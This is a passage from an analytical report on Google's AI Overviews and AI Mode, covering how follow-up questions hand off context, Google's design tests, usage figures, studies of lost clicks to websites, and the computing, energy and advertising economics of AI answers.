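The quality of the answer depends on how much context AI Mode receives. If it receives only the first search, it has the subject, weedy lawns, but not the three remedies the gardener has just read about. It might then recommend a vinegar spray that wasn't in the summary. If it also receives the text of the summary, it can compare the three remedies.

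Google's descriptions are vague enough to fit either case. On its help page, Google promises to carry over the context "from your original search". In January, it wrote of keeping the context "from AI Overviews", which suggests that the summary's text is included. Neither description specifies whether AI Mode also receives the pages the summary cited, the related searches behind it or the ordinary results.

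Passing on the summary could spread its mistakes. In the Oumi test, an AI Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Someone who then asked what else opened in Jamaica that year would get an answer about the wrong year, unless AI Mode checked the date again.

The longer summary covers all the ordinary results before the gardener asks a follow-up question. AI Mode then shows the links chosen for its own answer. The gardener has to close the conversation to compare that answer with the pages Google ranked for the first search. People cannot turn AI Overviews off, but they can select the Web filter after a search to see only text links.

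### Why AI Mode can disagree with the summary

A follow-up is a new question, so Google usually needs different pages to answer it. For the original lawn question, Google would mostly find gardening sites. Once the gardener mentions a dog, pages from vets and pet charities become more relevant.

Google's choice of links also depends on layout. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a November 2026 document in which Google describes balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources. A page could therefore support both answers but be linked in only one.

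The model may also change. Southern reported that AI Overviews use AI Mode's default model only for the hardest questions, so one model can write the summary for an easy question and another can answer the follow-up. Neither feature names its model on the page, so users see no sign of the change.

AI Mode may also have more information about the person asking. In May, Google extended Personal Intelligence, which lets people connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, to nearly 200 countries and territories. If the person has connected them, the answer could draw on details that the summary didn't use.

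Some of the difference would remain even with the same question, model and user. Schulte and colleagues found that AI Mode and three chatbots cited substantially different sources when asked the same question twice in a day. A different link after a follow-up is therefore weak evidence that Google rejected the earlier source. It matters more if the facts change, because the conversation looks continuous and the user may not realize that a different system is answering.

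### What Google tested

Google tried several designs before saying publicly that people preferred the new one. In August 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overview Ask Anything Box Leads To AI Mode* showed an "Ask anything" box inside the summary. The October version sent people to AI Mode as soon as they tapped "Show more".

On 1 December, Stein announced a test on phones worldwide. PPC Land described a design with "Ask anything" at the bottom of the expanded summary, close to the one Google released in January. It also reported that Google had not disclosed what share of users would see the test. *Google Search adding seamless transition from AI Overviews to AI Mode* reported that the test was not yet live on the accounts Li checked.

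Eight weeks later, Stein wrote that people in Google's testing preferred the new design, but published no data. "Prefer" could mean that people chose the new design in a survey, or that they asked more follow-up questions when they had it.

More follow-up questions would be weak evidence that people prefer to search this way. A text box in plain view will get more use than a button at the end of a summary, whatever people think of the answers. Some people ask again because the first answer didn't help, and others may type in the box expecting ordinary search results, as the SEO consultant Lily Ray predicted in December.

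Google made a similar claim in August 2026, when it began showing some summaries at full length. A spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that, according to Google's research, users found Search more helpful and would "engage deeper in follow-up exploration", but gave no numbers for this claim either. The preference is plausible but unproven. Google could support both claims by randomly assigning people to the old and new designs and publishing how often each group found what it needed, returned to the results or repeated the search.

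### The move to desktop

Google tested the phone design on desktop in April 2026. In the test, "Show more" opened a page that looked like AI Mode, but users could still scroll down to the full search results (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Testing Jumping To AI Mode Directly From AIOs ON DESKTOP*, 2026). On 19 May, Google made follow-up questions available on desktop worldwide. AI Overviews, which were not available in France in January, launched there in July, according to Search Engine Journal.

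The desktop release came with a new search box, which Google called the biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years. It grows as the user types, suggests ways to word the question, and accepts images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs as well as text. 9to5Google reported that shortcuts under the box lead to AI Mode, voice search and an image tool. Google promised that people would continue to get "a range of results from Search", so typing in the box does not in itself open AI Mode.

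VentureBeat described the May release as an architectural change that unified AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) refers to "one, seamless AI Search experience", but in the steps it lists, the user still gets a results page with a summary and then asks a follow-up in AI Mode. Google joined the two features for users but continued to announce separate models for them.

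The summaries have also come to resemble AI Mode. Southern's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google's custom layouts and interactive tools, which started in AI Mode, began to reach AI Overviews in August. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) reports that later that month, some summaries began to open at full length with the "Ask anything" box already visible.

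In *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, Kerns (2026) got a fully expanded summary on desktop for every request to define a term. Many of these summaries filled the browser window, so the links were visible only after scrolling. On a phone, the same searches still produced a short summary that required a tap to expand. Google cancels the expansion if the user has already started to scroll, so they don't lose their place.

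In November, the SEO consultant Glenn Gabe noticed expanded definitions too and thought they were new because recent saved pages showed the summaries collapsed or missing. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*, reported that Google was now expanding all of them. Kerns had seen the same thing more than ten weeks earlier, so Google may have started with some users, or turned the feature off and on again.

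Two days later, Gabe found a results page with neither the "Ask anything" box nor the AI Mode tab. Schwartz could not reproduce it and thought it might be one of Google's routine tests of hiding a feature from some users (*Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, 2026). In late November, Google made AI Mode easier to reach again by turning the AI Mode button on its homepage into a switch between AI Mode and ordinary Search (Schwartz, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, 2026). Pressing the button opens a sidebar and suggested prompts, and pressing it again brings back ordinary Search.

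### How much people use AI Mode

Google's main figure for AI Mode is its number of monthly users, which had passed one billion by May 2026, according to *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026). Mohan also reported that queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Four doublings would be a sixteenfold increase, but Google did not give the starting number, and much of the growth must have come from opening AI Mode in more countries.

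Datos, a company owned by Semrush, measures something else. It records the browsing of a panel of tens of millions of desktop users and calculates what share of their web visits go to AI Mode. PPC Land reported its figures up to March, and Search Engine Journal those from the second-quarter report:

| Period | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---:|---:|
| December 2025 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| February 2026 | 0.10% | 0.11% |
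| March 2026 | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| Second-quarter report, 2026 | 0.13% | 0.29% |

The percentages in the table are shares of all desktop web visits, including those to shops, email and news sites. In a later reference article, PPC Land described the US figure as a share of desktop search events, which makes AI Mode look smaller than it is. PPC Land reported from Datos's data for late 2025 that traditional search accounts for only about 10% of desktop activity. On that basis, the March US figure would be equivalent to very roughly 1.6% of traditional search activity.

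A large number of users and a tiny share of visits are compatible. Imagine 1,000 people who each make 1,000 desktop visits a month, or a million visits in total. If 500 of them open AI Mode three times each, it gets 1,500 visits. Half of the people count as monthly users, yet AI Mode's share of visits is only 0.15%. (These numbers are invented.)

The two sources also cover different devices and places. Google counts users worldwide, while Datos's *State of Search Q2 2026* covers the United States, the EU and the UK. Datos's desktop panel leaves out phones, which account for about two-thirds of searches, according to Rand Fishkin, chief executive of SparkToro, who works on the report with Datos. This is a serious gap for studying the January change, because the follow-up link worked only on phones until May.

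The second-quarter figures are more informative about the desktop version because the quarter included the first six weeks of follow-up questions on desktop. AI Mode's share fell slightly in the United States, although Fishkin had suggested after the March increase that it "could end in double digit percentages". In Europe it kept rising. If the new link had caused a surge of conversations on American desktops, these data should show it, unless Datos has trouble detecting conversations that begin on a results page.

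### How often a summary leads to a follow-up

Neither Google's user total nor Datos's share of visits measures how many AI Overviews lead to a follow-up question. Google came closest on its *Q4 earnings call*, when it said that "a significant portion" of AI Mode queries now led to one. That includes queries from people who opened AI Mode from its own tab, and leaves out everyone who read an AI Overview and stopped there.

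Google says about 2.5 billion people see AI Overviews each month and about 1 billion use AI Mode. At most, then, roughly 40% of people who see the overviews ask a follow-up question in a given month, and that would require every AI Mode user to have arrived through a follow-up. The share of individual summaries that lead to a question must be much lower, because most people see many summaries in a month and are counted if they ask just one follow-up.

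Growth in searches doesn't measure this handoff either. In October, Pichai credited AI features with the strongest growth in Google queries in five years, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. If Google counts each follow-up as a query, a gardener who needs three questions to learn what one good page would have explained adds three queries to the total. To measure the handoff, Google would have to publish how many summaries it shows, how many of them people expand and how many lead to a typed question.

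## What AI answers do to clicks on websites

Someone who learns from an AI summary how to treat a weedy lawn may have no reason to open the gardening site it cites. Researchers mostly measure this loss using the click-through rate, which is the share of views of a page or link that lead to a click, and zero-click searches, which end without a visit to an outside website.

Up to 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click to a public website in the first four months of 2026, according to SparkToro's analysis of Similarweb data, reported in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. That total doesn't show how much AI answers contributed, because people looking for a sports score or the weather often had no need to leave Google even without AI answers. Measuring the effect of AI Overviews requires knowing what people would have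 done without them.

### The experiment that hid the summaries

The best evidence comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. All used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

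The extension also assigned each person at random to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the remaining results up to close the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. In the first two groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or were unsure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behavior to suit the researchers.

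Google produced a summary for about 42% of the searches. The extension could tell when it had removed one, which let Agarwal and Sen compare the same kinds of searches in both groups:

| | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Searches for which Google produced a summary** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
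| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

Showing the summary reduced clicks by 38% and made zero-click searches 33% more common. The click counts exclude ads but include links inside the summary, so they already account for visits from its citations. For the other searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the small differences between the groups could be due to chance. This is consistent with the summaries causing the difference in the upper rows.

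The 38% applies only to searches with a summary. Across all searches, people in the control group made 0.52 clicks per search, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by people whose summaries were hidden. Even without summaries, half of all searches ended without a click, so AI Overviews account for only some zero-click searches.

Nearly all of the loss came from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. When a summary appeared there, the first ordinary result received 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. Summaries lower down made no measurable difference. But Google chooses the position and may put summaries lower for questions where people would click anyway, so moving every summary down might not restore all the clicks.

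A June revision of the paper, covered by PPC Land, puts the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in zero-click searches at 34.5%. In the revision, hiding summaries added 0.26 clicks to the average search for information, but had no clear effect when people wanted a particular website or meant to buy something. Those last two groups were small, so the experiment could have missed an effect.

### Whether people lost anything without the summaries

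Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it almost identically, at around 4 on a five-point scale. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, a podcast interview with Seufert, Agarwal cautioned that people answered the survey after two weeks and may have forgotten small gains in convenience. The survey could detect larger differences, since people sent to AI Mode rated their overall satisfaction more than a point lower.

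People were about as satisfied when they had to open a website as when they had an AI summary, but this doesn't show that the summaries are useless. People clicked less when they had one, so many evidently found enough in it to stop.

The effect seems to last a little longer than two weeks. Sen told Seufert that about 60% of participants kept the extension after their final payment. The researchers then swapped the two main groups, and clicks rose again for the people whose summaries were hidden.

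The experiment provides weaker evidence about advertising and how often people search. Agarwal and Sen found no change in either, but their margin of error for searches is plus or minus about 17, on an average of 98 per person. Summaries could therefore have noticeably increased searches without the researchers detecting it. The sample was also smaller than the roughly 1,500 people planned in the study's registration (Agarwal and Sen, 2026, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*).

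### What happened to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studied far more visits but could not assign summaries at random. Instead, it relied on Google launching AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, when Germany and France did not yet have them. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe.

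The researchers compared visits from search engines to the same articles in different languages, from December 2023 to December 2024. One comparison covered 499,927 articles in English and German, the other 530,873 in English and French. The table gives average monthly visits per article:

| Edition | Before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English, articles matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
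| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, articles matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Visits fell in every edition, so AI Overviews cannot explain the whole English decline. If English visits had fallen by the same proportion as German ones, the average article would have had about 3,764 a month. The actual figure was 5.45% lower, which is the study's estimate of the effect. The same calculation with French gives 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

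This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the editions would have followed the same trend without Google's summaries. If English readers moved to chatbots faster than German and French readers after May 2024, the estimated effect of the summaries would wrongly include those lost visits. The researchers found no English decline relative to the other editions in the months before the launch, which supports this assumption. But the result would no longer be statistically clear if the later trends diverged by much more than 40% of the largest pre-launch divergence in the German comparison, or 35% in the French one. A comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 16.53%, so the size of the estimate also depends on the comparison language.

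The loss of around 5% is an average over all visits from search engines, including those from countries without summaries and from searches that didn't produce one, so it isn't directly comparable with the experiment's 38%. If the whole loss fell on American readers using Google, and Google supplied 90% of search visits, a 5% loss overall would be about 14% of those readers' visits, which is not far from the experiment's 19% for all searches. This is only a rough check, and 14% is probably too high because Google extended AI Overviews to other English-speaking countries later in 2024.

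### What Pew's panel did

Pew Research Center observed people's ordinary browsing without changing what they saw. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the searches of 900 US adults in March 2025, eight months before Google launched Gemini 3.

| What people did next | With a summary | Without a summary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
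| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Summaries tend to appear for questions and longer searches, and such searches may lead to fewer clicks for other reasons. Chapekis and colleagues therefore adjusted for the length and wording of searches and for each person's habits. The differences remained, but the researchers make no claim about what caused them.

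They also couldn't see the pages exactly as the panel had, so they repeated the searches on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks later, and recorded whether a summary appeared then. Since summaries come and go, some searches probably ended up in the wrong group, which would tend to make the difference look smaller. The 1% covers only the first three sources in each summary, the most Google displayed on a desktop computer without a further click.

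Links in the summaries supplied about 8% of all clicks in the later experiment, Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket. Pew's 1% is a share of page visits rather than clicks, so the two figures are closer than they seem. By either measure, the citations replaced only a small part of the lost visits.

### Ahrefs and the top result

*AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) reports the best-known figure from the SEO industry. Ahrefs compared 150,000 keywords that had an AI Overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational keywords that did not. For each group, it looked up the desktop click-through rate of the first ordinary result in December 2023, before AI Overviews existed, and in December 2025.

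The click rate for keywords that later got summaries fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, while the rate for the other group fell from 7.6% to 3.9%. If the first group's rate had fallen by the same proportion as the second's, it would have been 3.7%. The actual 1.6% is 58% below that. The estimated loss is smaller for results lower on the page, at 19.4% for the tenth result.

Law writes that for every 100 clicks a top page could "historically" earn, Google now keeps 58. The calculation doesn't support this, because it compares the actual 2025 click rate with an estimate for the same year rather than with an earlier rate. The top page's clicks per view fell 78% from 2023 to 2025, but much of that drop also occurred for keywords without an AI summary.

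The comparison is better than a simple before-and-after one, and the two groups had almost the same click-through rate at the start. They may still have changed differently over two years, because Google chose which keywords got summaries and people may have started taking those same questions to ChatGPT. The data also end a month before Gemini 3 became the default in AI Overviews, so the switch cannot have caused the 58%.

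### Seer's rebound in early 2026

Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) tracks 5.47 million queries relevant to 53 brands. For queries with an AI Overview, the click-through rate of ordinary results fell from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% in December 2025. It had risen to 2.4% by February 2026, although Seer had expected the decline to continue.

The new model probably did not cause most of this recovery. Click-through rates were already above Seer's forecast in January, when Gemini 3 was the default for only the last five days. Rates also rose for queries without summaries, from 3.2% in December to 3.8% in February. Seer did not adjust for the season, and people may search differently in December.

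Seer labeled each query by whether it had a summary at the end of the period and applied that label to every earlier month. The "summary" group therefore includes some queries that had no summary in early 2025. This may be why that group started the year with a higher click-through rate than the group without summaries.

A falling click-through rate doesn't always mean fewer visitors. Between September and October 2025, the rate for brands cited in AI summaries fell from 2.52% to 1.21%, but their clicks stayed at about 400,000 a month. The rate fell because their pages appeared in results more than twice as often.

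Seer Interactive also compared informational queries by whether the summary cited the brand:

| Informational queries | Clicks per million views |
|---|---:|
| No summary | 33,500 |
| Summary that cites the brand | 20,743 |
| Summary that does not cite the brand | 9,445 |

Brands got more than twice as many clicks when cited, but the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Google may cite a brand more often when its page ranks first or when people already want that brand, and either would bring clicks without a citation.

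### How a correlation can mislead

Google tends to show summaries for questions it can answer on the results page, and some of those questions never drew many clicks. Suppose 100 people ask how many feet are in a mile and 10 of them click a result, whether or not they see a summary. Another 100 people look for hiking boots, and 40 click. If Google shows summaries only for the first question, searches with summaries have 75% fewer clicks even though the summaries changed nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

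The experiment gives an idea of how large this distortion is. With summaries hidden, searches that would have had one drew 0.61 clicks, against 0.66 for the rest, so the questions themselves led to only about 8% fewer clicks. In the control group, searches with a summary drew 0.38 clicks and those without drew 0.63. Comparing only those two figures gives a 40% difference, which is close to the true effect of 38%.

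This makes Pew's findings stronger evidence that AI summaries reduce clicks, but it doesn't do the same for every industry figure. The mix of questions also changes over time. Seer suspects that as Google adds summaries to more questions with simple answers, the queries left without one increasingly come from people who intend to visit a site. The gap in click rates between queries with and without summaries can then widen even if each summary has the same effect as before.

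### What Google says about traffic

Google disputes that its AI features have greatly reduced traffic to websites. Reid wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (August 2025) that total unpaid clicks from Search to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", those where the user doesn't quickly go back. Reid also said outside reports used flawed methods. PPC Land reports that Google separately objected to Pew's method and choice of queries.

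Total clicks can stay stable while clicks per search fall. If people search 25% more and click 20% less often each time, the total stays the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). The total also doesn't show which sites gained and which lost, as Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* pointed out at the time. Publishers in a Digital Content Next survey, cited by Xu and colleagues, reported a median fall of 10% in visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025. Both that figure and Google's could be right if other kinds of sites gained.

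The claim about quality is easier to test. PPC Land reports that in the revised version of the experiment, people whose summaries were hidden were no more likely than people who saw them to press the back button or leave a site within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on the page. If summaries mainly removed worthless visits, the extra clicks made without them should have led to more quick exits and shorter visits.

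### The click data Google has released

For two years, site owners could not separate clicks on AI answers from other clicks. On 3 June 2026, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a new report in Search Console, its free tool for site owners. The report counted only impressions, the times a site appeared in an AI feature. According to TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*, Google was saying by August that these features sent billions of clicks a week, but it still did not give site owners click figures for their own sites.

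Google added clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console on 1 December, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). Google also said that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales could not confirm this for most of the sites he checked in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (2026). AI impressions had risen on all of them, but click-through rates had fallen on most.

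*Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) compiles figures from ten sites with a combined total of about 165 million AI impressions and 250,000 clicks. The combined click-through rate was 0.15%, but individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. One site supplied 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks. Without it, the combined rate would be about 0.7%. Search Engine Roundtable had a rate of 0.7% in AI features, compared with 0.4% in Search overall.

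Results like these can be consistent with Google's statement, because Google counts every site equally, while a combined rate mostly reflects the largest sites. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) covers a ten-site check in which the AI click-through rate was less than half the rate for web search. This difference in counting may also explain that result.

But none of these figures measures lost visits. Although Search Console can count the people who clicked a link in a summary, it cannot count those who would have clicked an ordinary result without the summary.

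Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reported on a site that withdrew from Google's AI features as a test. The site estimated that these features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google, and it saw a possible rise in clicks on its ordinary listings. Withdrawing removes a site's link from the summary but leaves the summary on the page, so the test also could not show how many visits the site lost to the summary itself.

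### What can be said about the January change

No published study isolates how either the new model or the follow-up link affects clicks. Agarwal and Sen collected data from 7 January to 10 February 2026, before and after the switch, but have not published separate results for the two periods. Such a comparison would be weak anyway, because the study had so few participants and a bug was hiding some summaries' sources by 29 January. The experiment couldn't measure the follow-up link's effect because the link worked only on phones and the extension used in the study worked only on desktop computers.

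A later study found that the click-through rate of Google's top result fell 44% in 2026, by 88% on desktop but only 3% on phones (Goodwin, 2026, *Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026*). At first sight, this suggests that the follow-up link did little harm to clicks, since phones had it from January and desktop computers only from May.

Click-through rate is the wrong measure of how follow-up questions in AI Mode affect clicks. When someone asks a follow-up there instead of starting a new search, Google never shows the ordinary results page that the new search would have produced. Sites that would have appeared on that page lose both a possible click and an impression, so their click-through rate may not change. The desktop figure is also hard to interpret because the second result now has a higher rate than the first, which suggests that a change in the page layout or in how Google counts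 impressions may have contributed to the figure.

Search Console's report combines AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a site owner cannot see how many clicks came from people who had asked a follow-up question.

### A worked estimate for 100 follow-up questions

There is no direct evidence, but in the experiment's third group, people sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group left the study or installed another extension to avoid AI Mode. Those who stayed may have been unusually fond of AI answers.

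The following estimate for websites as a whole makes three assumptions:

- 100 people ask a follow-up question, and each would otherwise have made one new Google search.
- Those searches would have led to 52 clicks, the average for all searches in the control group, or to 38 if every one had brought up an AI Overview.
- The follow-up link does not change how often people click on the first results page.

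The change in clicks is 100 × (*a* − *b*), where *a* is the number of clicks per question in AI Mode and *b* is the number per ordinary search.

| Assumed clicks per question in AI Mode | Clicks from 100 follow-ups | Change if new searches average 0.52 clicks | Change if they average 0.38 clicks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.18 | 18 | −34 | −20 |
| 0.36 | 36 | −16 | −2 |
| 0.52 | 52 | 0 | +14 |
| 0.60 | 60 | +8 | +22 |

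The second row uses the experiment's AI Mode figure. Websites lose 16 clicks if the new searches would have been average ones, but only two if all of them would have shown an AI Overview. The smaller loss may be closer to the truth, since many follow-ups are the kind of question that brings up an AI Overview.

The first row may be more realistic for AI Mode, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, including any clicks after later questions. If the average conversation contained two questions, 0.36 clicks per conversation would be 0.18 per question. The last two rows show what would have to be true for websites to break even or gain.

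The first assumption probably overstates the loss. Some people ask a follow-up only because the box is there, so any click that results is an extra visit for a website. With 0.36 clicks per question in AI Mode and 0.52 per ordinary search, websites would break even if about 69 of the 100 follow-ups replaced a search. If only 50 did, websites would lose 26 clicks from searches and get 36 from follow-ups, a net gain of 10.

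The third assumption may err in the other direction. The expanded summary hides the ordinary results on phones, so some people may never reach links they would have clicked, and the estimate leaves out those lost clicks.

### The data that would settle it

A randomized test on phones would show how the follow-up box affects clicks to outside websites if Google published total clicks per person with and without the box. The totals would need to combine clicks from ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Counting per person would account for both the searches that follow-ups replace and the extra questions that people ask. Separate totals for large and small sites would show whether one group gained clicks while the other lost them.

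Outside researchers could run a smaller version, though only on desktop computers. An extension like Agarwal and Sen's could leave the summary in place and hide only the "Ask anything" box for half of the participants. This would separate the effect of the follow-up link from that of the summary above it.

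## What the answers cost Google and how it earns from them

Google does most of the work for a list of links in advance, when it crawls and indexes the web, and spreads the expense over every later search. An AI answer requires much more new work for each question. Google recovers this expense mainly by selling ads, which may or may not appear on a page with an AI summary.

### Why an AI answer costs more than a list of links

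A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes up time on an expensive chip. Writing a token usually costs several times as much as reading one, because the model can read a whole passage at once but has to write one token at a time, repeating the calculation for each.

Reading can still make up much of the cost. Suppose Google answers the lawn question by giving the model 500 words from each of eight pages, and the model writes a 200-word summary. The model reads 4,000 words, 20 times as many as it writes. Query fan-out raises the cost because Google has to run extra searches and the model has to read the results.

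Reasoning models also write intermediate steps, which the user may never see. If the model writes 1,000 words of reasoning before a 200-word summary, Google pays to generate all 1,200 words. Google has not disclosed how much reasoning goes into a typical AI Overview.

Conversations in AI Mode add another cost, because the model needs the earlier questions and answers to understand each new one. If every exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 for the first question, 2,000 for the second and so on. For *n* questions, the total is:

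1,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1) / 2

A conversation of five questions uses 15,000 tokens, three times as many as five unrelated searches. Ten questions use 55,000, five and a half times as many as ten unrelated searches. Google can avoid reprocessing most of the earlier text by keeping the model's calculations in memory, but that memory also costs money. The follow-up link therefore leads people from a single short answer into a conversation that gets more expensive as it goes on.

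### How Google can reduce the cost

Using a small model for most questions saves money, as the routing example showed. Google can also store an answer to a common question and show it to the next person who asks. This works best for questions whose answers don't change, such as how many feet are in a mile. It barely works for follow-ups, since few conversations are identical.

Google has not said how often it reuses AI Overviews. It evidently doesn't always reuse them, because the same query sent twice at the same moment can bring up different sources. Google could still save work by storing some of what goes into an overview, such as the search results.

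Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai said the TPU 8i, a new chip for running models, delivers 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation. At that rate, the same work would cost about 44% less. Google had introduced the chip the week before, so it probably contributed little to the savings Pichai reported for Search on the same call.

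### What Alphabet has disclosed about its costs

Pichai said in April that Google had cut the cost of "core AI responses" by more than 30% since upgrading AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3, and he credited hardware and engineering improvements. This was the only cost figure specific to Search that Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave on its first two earnings calls of 2026.

Pichai did not define a core response or give its cost in dollars. The wording suggests that the 30% cut is measured from the cost just after the upgrade, so it would not show that Gemini 3 is cheaper than the model it replaced. If the upgrade had at first doubled the cost of an answer, a 30% cut would still leave it 40% above the old level.

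A lower cost per answer doesn't necessarily lower the total cost. After a 30% cut in the cost per answer, Google would spend as much as before if it generated 43% more answers. AI Mode has probably passed that point, given how fast its queries have grown.

Pichai had given a larger figure in February, when he said on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google had lowered "Gemini serving unit costs by 78% over 2025" by improving its models and making better use of its machines. The figure covers Gemini in general, including the Gemini app and possibly the models that Google rents to other companies, so it doesn't show how much cheaper AI Overviews became. Pichai also didn't explain what a unit was. If it was a token, and answers used more tokens than before, the cost per answer fell by less than 78%.

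Capital spending is even harder to connect to Search. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025 on long-lived assets, mostly servers, data centers and networks. In February it forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, and in April it raised the range by $5 billion to include its purchase of Intersect, a data-center and energy company. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter alone, or 121% of the cash its operations brought in. Meeting the plan for the year would take another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter.

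Alphabet's capital spending also pays for training new models, serving Google Cloud customers and funding ventures such as the driverless-car company Waymo. Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, so its customers probably account for much of the increase in spending. Dividing the total by the number of AI answers would therefore greatly overstate what each one costs.

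Part of the spending is charged to Search as depreciation, which spreads the price of a server over the years it is in use. Alphabet's depreciation rose 38% in 2025, to $21.1 billion, and the company expected faster growth in 2026. Alphabet charges its divisions according to how much computing they use, but does not publish Search's share.

Answering searches also has an opportunity cost, because Google can't rent out the chips it is using to generate free summaries. Pichai said in April that Google was short of computing capacity and that Cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand.

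### A rough estimate of the energy used

Google has published an energy figure for the Gemini app, though not for AI Overviews. Its August 2025 paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, put the median text prompt in the app at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about a minute and a half. The figure includes idle backup machines and cooling, but leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device. Google measured it in May 2025, before Gemini 3 existed, and a median gives little indication of how much energy the most demanding prompts use.

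An AI Overview could use less energy than that, because it is short, may come from a small model and may sometimes be a stored copy. It could also use more, since Google runs several searches and the model reads the results. The estimate below therefore allows for anything from about a fifth of the app's figure to about three times as much:

| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
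| Google searches per year | 5 trillion | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Share with an AI Overview | 13.7% | 18% | 42% |
| AI Overviews per year | 0.69 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| Energy per overview (assumed) | 0.05 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 0.7 Wh |
| Energy per year | 34 GWh | 216 GWh | 1,470 GWh |
| Average power | 4 MW | 25 MW | 168 MW |

The number of searches comes from Google. The three shares come from the trending searches in spring 2026, Pew's panel and the participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. All three sources cover only the United States, but the table applies the shares to the whole world. It excludes AI Mode, model training and the ordinary part of each search.

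The high result is about 43 times the low one, mostly because the energy per overview is so uncertain. Even in the high case, electricity looks like a minor expense for Google, costing about $120 million a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The chips and buildings probably cost much more, but there is no public figure for the full cost of an overview. Each additional tenth of a cent in cost per overview would add $0.7 billion to $2.1 billion a year, depending on how many overviews Google shows.

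### Which searches earn money

Advertisers bid to appear for a search and usually pay only when someone clicks. Most searches earn Google no money directly. On the April call, an analyst said that about 20% of queries have historically had ads. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, replied that AI could raise that share by better understanding what people want.

Alphabet took in roughly $250 billion from "Search and other" advertising in the four quarters to September 2026. That is about 5 cents for each of 5 trillion searches, or 25 cents for each search with ads if 20% of searches still show them. These averages are somewhat too high because the revenue includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play store.

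An AI Overview that cost a tenth of a cent would use 2% of the average revenue from a search. Google could easily afford this across Search as a whole, but the lawn question might bring in no money. The searches most likely to get a summary are often requests for information, so Google pays for many summaries with money it earns from searches for insurance or shoes.

### Ads on pages with an AI Overview

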